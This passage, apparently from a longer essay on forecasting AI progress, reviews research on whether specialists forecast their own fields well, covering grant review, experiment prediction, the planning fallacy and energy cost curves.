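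Some of those researchers can't take part honestly. In the comments on Steinhardt's second post, a participant in both his contest and the 2022 tournament said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. One reader thought he should have used what he knew, since the goal was accurate forecasts. Another replied that people who work at OpenAI or test its models have promised to keep its results secret, and that a forecast can reveal them. If everyone else who knew the score also skipped the question, the MMLU forecasts came only from people who didn't already know the answer.

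## Experts judging their own field outside AI

Few people who build leading AI models took part in the forecasting tournaments, so the results are weak evidence about whether closeness to a subject distorts judgement. Researchers in other fields have tested this more directly by assigning experts to questions at random or by asking specialists and outsiders to predict the same result.

### Reviewing proposals in one's own area

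Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school for their paper *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, about a third of whom had published on these diseases, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

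A librarian tagged each proposal with the standard keywords used to index medical papers, and the team measured how close each evaluator was to a proposal by comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, after the team adjusted for differences between proposals and in how harshly evaluators scored. The standard error was 0.33, so the true gap could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.5 points. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness probably caused the gap.

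Rivalry doesn't explain well why specialists give lower ratings to proposals close to their own work. An evaluator who wanted to hold back competitors should have been harshest on proposals that were both close to her work and highly original, but the team found no such pattern. They suggest instead that specialists notice more problems. Anyone can see why a cure would be valuable, but it takes a specialist to see that the proposed method will be hard to carry out. An honest specialist can therefore think less of a project than an honest outsider does. Yudkowsky made a similar point about AI researchers, who see every day how stupid their systems still are.

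Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so the specialists may have been right and the distant evaluators too generous. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores instead of everyone's moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50. There was also some evidence that the specialists were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. An evaluator who scores every project a point too low but ranks them correctly is still useful, because you can add the point back.

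The same study found that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The team measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Nearly all of the penalty came from the most novel fifth, since a little novelty raised the score. This result is less secure than the one on closeness because nobody can assign novelty at random. The team controlled for the topic, the length of the proposal and the applicant's record, but had that information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. It also couldn't rule out that highly novel projects do worse on average.

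Evaluators' scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for other proposals, though you might expect more disagreement about strange ideas. If some of these ideas had a small chance of a very large success, the evaluators didn't seem to see it.

Reviewers sometimes favour work close to their own. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Her 2013 draft specifies that the bias was in favour of those projects. Proposals that cited members of the reviewing committee were more likely to win a grant, and the committee's decisions on them also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely. That measure is imperfect, since papers on popular topics collect more citations. Li found that the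 extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias, so replacing specialists with impartial outsiders might lead to worse choices.

The two studies found opposite biases, perhaps because the reviewers worked under different conditions. The NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals in committee, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. People may be lenient toward colleagues they know but harsh on ideas they understand well. Boudreau and colleagues mention these differences but didn't test them. AI researchers commenting on a rival laboratory's chances know whose project it is, as the NIH reviewers did.

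Experts also seem to give criticism more weight than praise. In the experiments reported in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. This could be a mistake in a field where the leading work is secret, because one researcher who sees how to reach a breakthrough can be better evidence than one who doesn't, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed.

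### Predicting the results of experiments

Grant reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) avoided this problem by running an experiment before asking anyone to forecast its results. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under one of 18 conditions. Some conditions offered a bonus, and others a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then told 208 economists and psychologists the results of three conditions and asked them to predict workers' effort in the other 15. More than 1,200 students and online workers made the same forecasts.

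Academics who had published on a given kind of incentive predicted its effect no better than those who hadn't. The result is precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5 percent of the average error. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than others. AI Impacts had found that citations and seniority didn't predict when AI researchers expected human-level AI, but it couldn't check those forecasts against known outcomes, as this study could.

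The academics were better than the others at predicting the amount of effort, but no better at ranking the 15 conditions by effectiveness. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is 1 if the prediction is exactly right and about 0 if it is random. It averaged around 0.4 for academics, undergraduates, business students and online workers alike. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the online workers' ranking scored 0.95 and the academics' 0.83.

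Averaging the forecasts also made the predicted amounts more accurate. A typical academic missed by 169 points, about 9 percent of the average effort, while the average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 and was more accurate than 96 percent of the academics. Averaging only five academics' forecasts cut the error to 114. However, averaging only removes mistakes that differ from person to person. In one condition with very low pay, the average forecast was off by more than 200 points because the academics tended to make the same mistake. Averaging the answers to a survey of AI researchers would also leave in any mistake they share.

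The task was artificial, and forecasters spent about twenty minutes on all 15 predictions, so specialists might do better on questions where they can use more of what they know. Everybody also saw the same three results, and nobody had unpublished experiments of their own, which may be a frontier researcher's main advantage. The study is therefore better evidence about researchers who read the literature than about a team with unpublished results.

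DellaVigna and Pope's study also offers a way to choose forecasters. They picked out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, partly by how well the students had predicted other conditions in the experiment, and this group was 15 percent more accurate than the academics. The academics had expected the most cited among them to do best.

### Predicting one's own progress

People are usually too hopeful about their own work. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*, the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know most similar projects ran late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than a third met their own prediction. The 55-day average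 leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was higher.

The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then. Even people's worst-case predictions apparently assume that a project will go fairly smoothly.

Their forecasts were still informative. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer usually did. Multiplying every forecast by 1.6 (55.5 ÷ 33.9) would have corrected the average and kept most of the information about who would finish first. But that factor has to come from other data, such as the predicted and actual times of last year's students.

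Other experiments by Buehler and colleagues help explain the error. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go and said little about how long earlier work had taken. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something unusual that wouldn't happen again. Telling students to connect their past experience with the present task removed the bias. People predicting when somebody else would finish relied more on that person's past record and overestimated how long the work would take.

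Professionals, like students, underestimate how long tasks will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a study of professional engineers who consistently underestimated the time needed to overhaul equipment in power stations. A later paper, *Backward planning*, lists personal, academic and work-related tasks where other researchers have found the same error.

Yudkowsky discusses this bias in *Planning Fallacy*, where he recommends ignoring the special features of your project and asking how long similar ones took, or better still asking an experienced outsider. This is compatible with his argument that only the people with the most advanced knowledge can predict when a breakthrough will come, because the advice depends on having similar projects to count. Forecasters can use the records of thousands of past theses, and of quite a few AI benchmarks that went from very hard to saturated, but no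 such record exists for human-level AI.

### When hope wins and when doubt wins

A breakthrough happens when any team succeeds, so a researcher predicting its date has to judge both her own project and everyone else's. If she is too hopeful about her own and too doubtful about the rest, the first error makes her predicted date earlier and the second makes it later. The relative size of these effects depends on how many other teams there are.

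Suppose *n* teams are trying independent routes, and each really has a 10 percent chance of success within five years. Every team believes that its own chance is 30 percent and that each rival's is 2 percent. The chance that somebody succeeds, and the chance that each team would give, are

True chance = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Each team's estimate = 1 − 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

| Teams | True chance of a breakthrough | Each team's estimate |
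|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |

If each team in a field rates its own chance of a breakthrough three times too high and underrates the other teams, the overall error depends on how many teams there are. With one or two teams, their members expect the breakthrough too soon. With four, the errors cancel, and with ten or more, members expect it too late. A specialist who works on none of the routes underrates them all. If she gives each of ten teams a 2 percent chance, she puts the chance of a breakthrough at 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). I made up these percentages, and the teams may share an obstacle, as Gwern's ten routes could. But the same shift from expecting a breakthrough too soon to expecting it too late will happen in any field with enough independent teams if each overrates itself and underrates the others.

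Some of the AI record fits this. Zuckerberg expected too much from agents while his own company was building them, and Amodei's forecast about code was too early even for Anthropic. Noam Brown expected general reasoning to take a long time when he wasn't yet working on it at OpenAI, and Levy based his mistaken date for Go on the failings of one way to build a program. But Coulom had one of the strongest Go programs and still guessed ten years. The cases were also chosen for other reasons, and forecasts are easy to sort into hopeful and doubtful once you know how they turned out.

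The stage of the work should matter as well. A student writing a thesis knows that people finish theses and roughly what the remaining steps are, but a researcher who has no method can't make a plan to be overoptimistic about. So felt difficulty should dominate before anyone sees how to do something, and the planning fallacy afterward. Karpathy had no method for the Obama photograph and said success was very far away, while Hinton had one for reading scans and expected success too soon. Szilard is a counterexample, because he gave up on the chain reaction even though he already had the idea.

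### Experts against cost curves

Governments need to know what solar panels and batteries will cost, so energy researchers have compared experts' forecasts with simple formulas on a large scale. The experts' forecasts come from *expert elicitation*, a structured survey in which specialists give a range of likely costs. The formulas extend a curve fitted to past costs.

The best-known curve is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright (not one of the aviators) proposed in 1936. It relates the cost of a product to the total number made so far, *x*:

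C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

where *C₁* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how fast costs fall. Every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. A generalised form of Moore's law uses time instead, with costs falling by the same percentage every year. The two are almost the same if production grows steadily. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that battery costs fall 28 percent with each doubling and that production grows 60 percent a year. At that rate production doubles about every year and a half, so costs fall by about 20 percent a year.

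Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies, made over the previous decade or so, with forecasts from four cost-curve models that used only the data available at the time. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, and the actual cost fell inside the models' ranges much more often. The experts were also overconfident, which is a common finding. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual values too often fall outside experts' ranges.

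Both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies, so extending the trend reduced the error but didn't remove it. The test covered at most ten years, and the six technologies aren't independent cases, since the same policies and market forces affected many of them. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the climate research centre CMCC, warns against concluding that curves generally predict better than experts.

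Expert judgment and trend extrapolation both underestimated how far wind power costs would fall. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 leading wind experts in 2015 for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*. By 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), costs on land and at sea had fallen below the experts' low-cost case, to which they had given a 10 percent chance. For wind farms on land, the recent learning rate was two to four times the long-term one, so extending the long-term trend would also have overestimated costs. In a new survey, 140 experts predicted costs about half as high as those predicted in 2015. Like the AI researchers who revised their dates after ChatGPT, they changed their forecasts after the surprise.

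The error on batteries was larger. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The average forecast was that battery packs would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but they reached that price in 2024.

One possible reason is fear of embarrassment. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz, a business news site, that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. Mowshowitz suspected something similar of AI researchers. But fear of ridicule can't be the whole explanation, because the curves in Meng's comparison were also too high, and they came from formulas. Energy experts are also not always too pessimistic. Specialists in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to be cheaper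 than it turned out to be.

### Formulas and judgement

Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) reported that rates of progress have a lot in common across a wide range of technologies. When a technology is too new to have a long record, forecasters can therefore start from measured trends in others. Brundage also thought AI forecasters were too concerned with the date of human-level AI, and should model progress that falls short of human ability or goes beyond it.

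In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to an earlier date and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. This is a better test than showing that a formula fits past data, since a formula with enough adjustable parts will fit almost any history.

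The forecaster still has to decide when a trend will end. If battery costs kept falling 20 percent a year from $100, a pack would cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2050 (100 × 0.8²⁶). *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* forecasts $27 instead. Reaching that price takes only four more doublings of production (0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27), so the forecast implies that production will grow much more slowly. Forecasters can also be too quick to assume a limit. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) found that costs had repeatedly fallen below the minimums that modellers had set.

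Forecasts for new technologies depend even more on judgement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) looks at machines that make hydrogen from water. A forecaster has to decide, for example, whether experience with one design or in one country lowers costs for other designs or countries. Different reasonable answers lead to very different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. The trend in computer Go had the same problem, because the predicted date depended on which handicap matches you included.

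Some progress in AI follows a measurable curve, as battery prices do. Kaplan's scaling law has the same form as Wright's law, with computation in place of production, and it predicted GPT-3's loss very well. The lesson from energy, that experts should start from the measured curve, probably also applies to losses, computing costs and benchmark scores that rise steadily. It applies less well to new abilities. If you know what a battery pack will cost, you can work out whether an electric truck is worth buying, but nobody could work out from GPT-3's loss whether the model could add three-digit numbers. Experts also have no measured curve to start from when predicting a proof that nobody has found.

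Experts can still help forecast costs when a technology has no cost curve to extend, if you ask them about something they can judge reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which specialists rate how complicated a technology's parts are and how much each one needs adapting to its site, instead of predicting costs. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. When researchers tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs.

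Doing the same for AI would require researchers' descriptions of many past problems, written before anyone solved them, and the time each solution took. The descriptions might include whether a computer can check the answer, how much training data exists, and whether any method works even occasionally. The last of these mattered a great deal for reasoning models. AI Impacts' 32 milestones would be a start, but its survey asked researchers when each would be reached, and the energy experts answered that kind of question badly.
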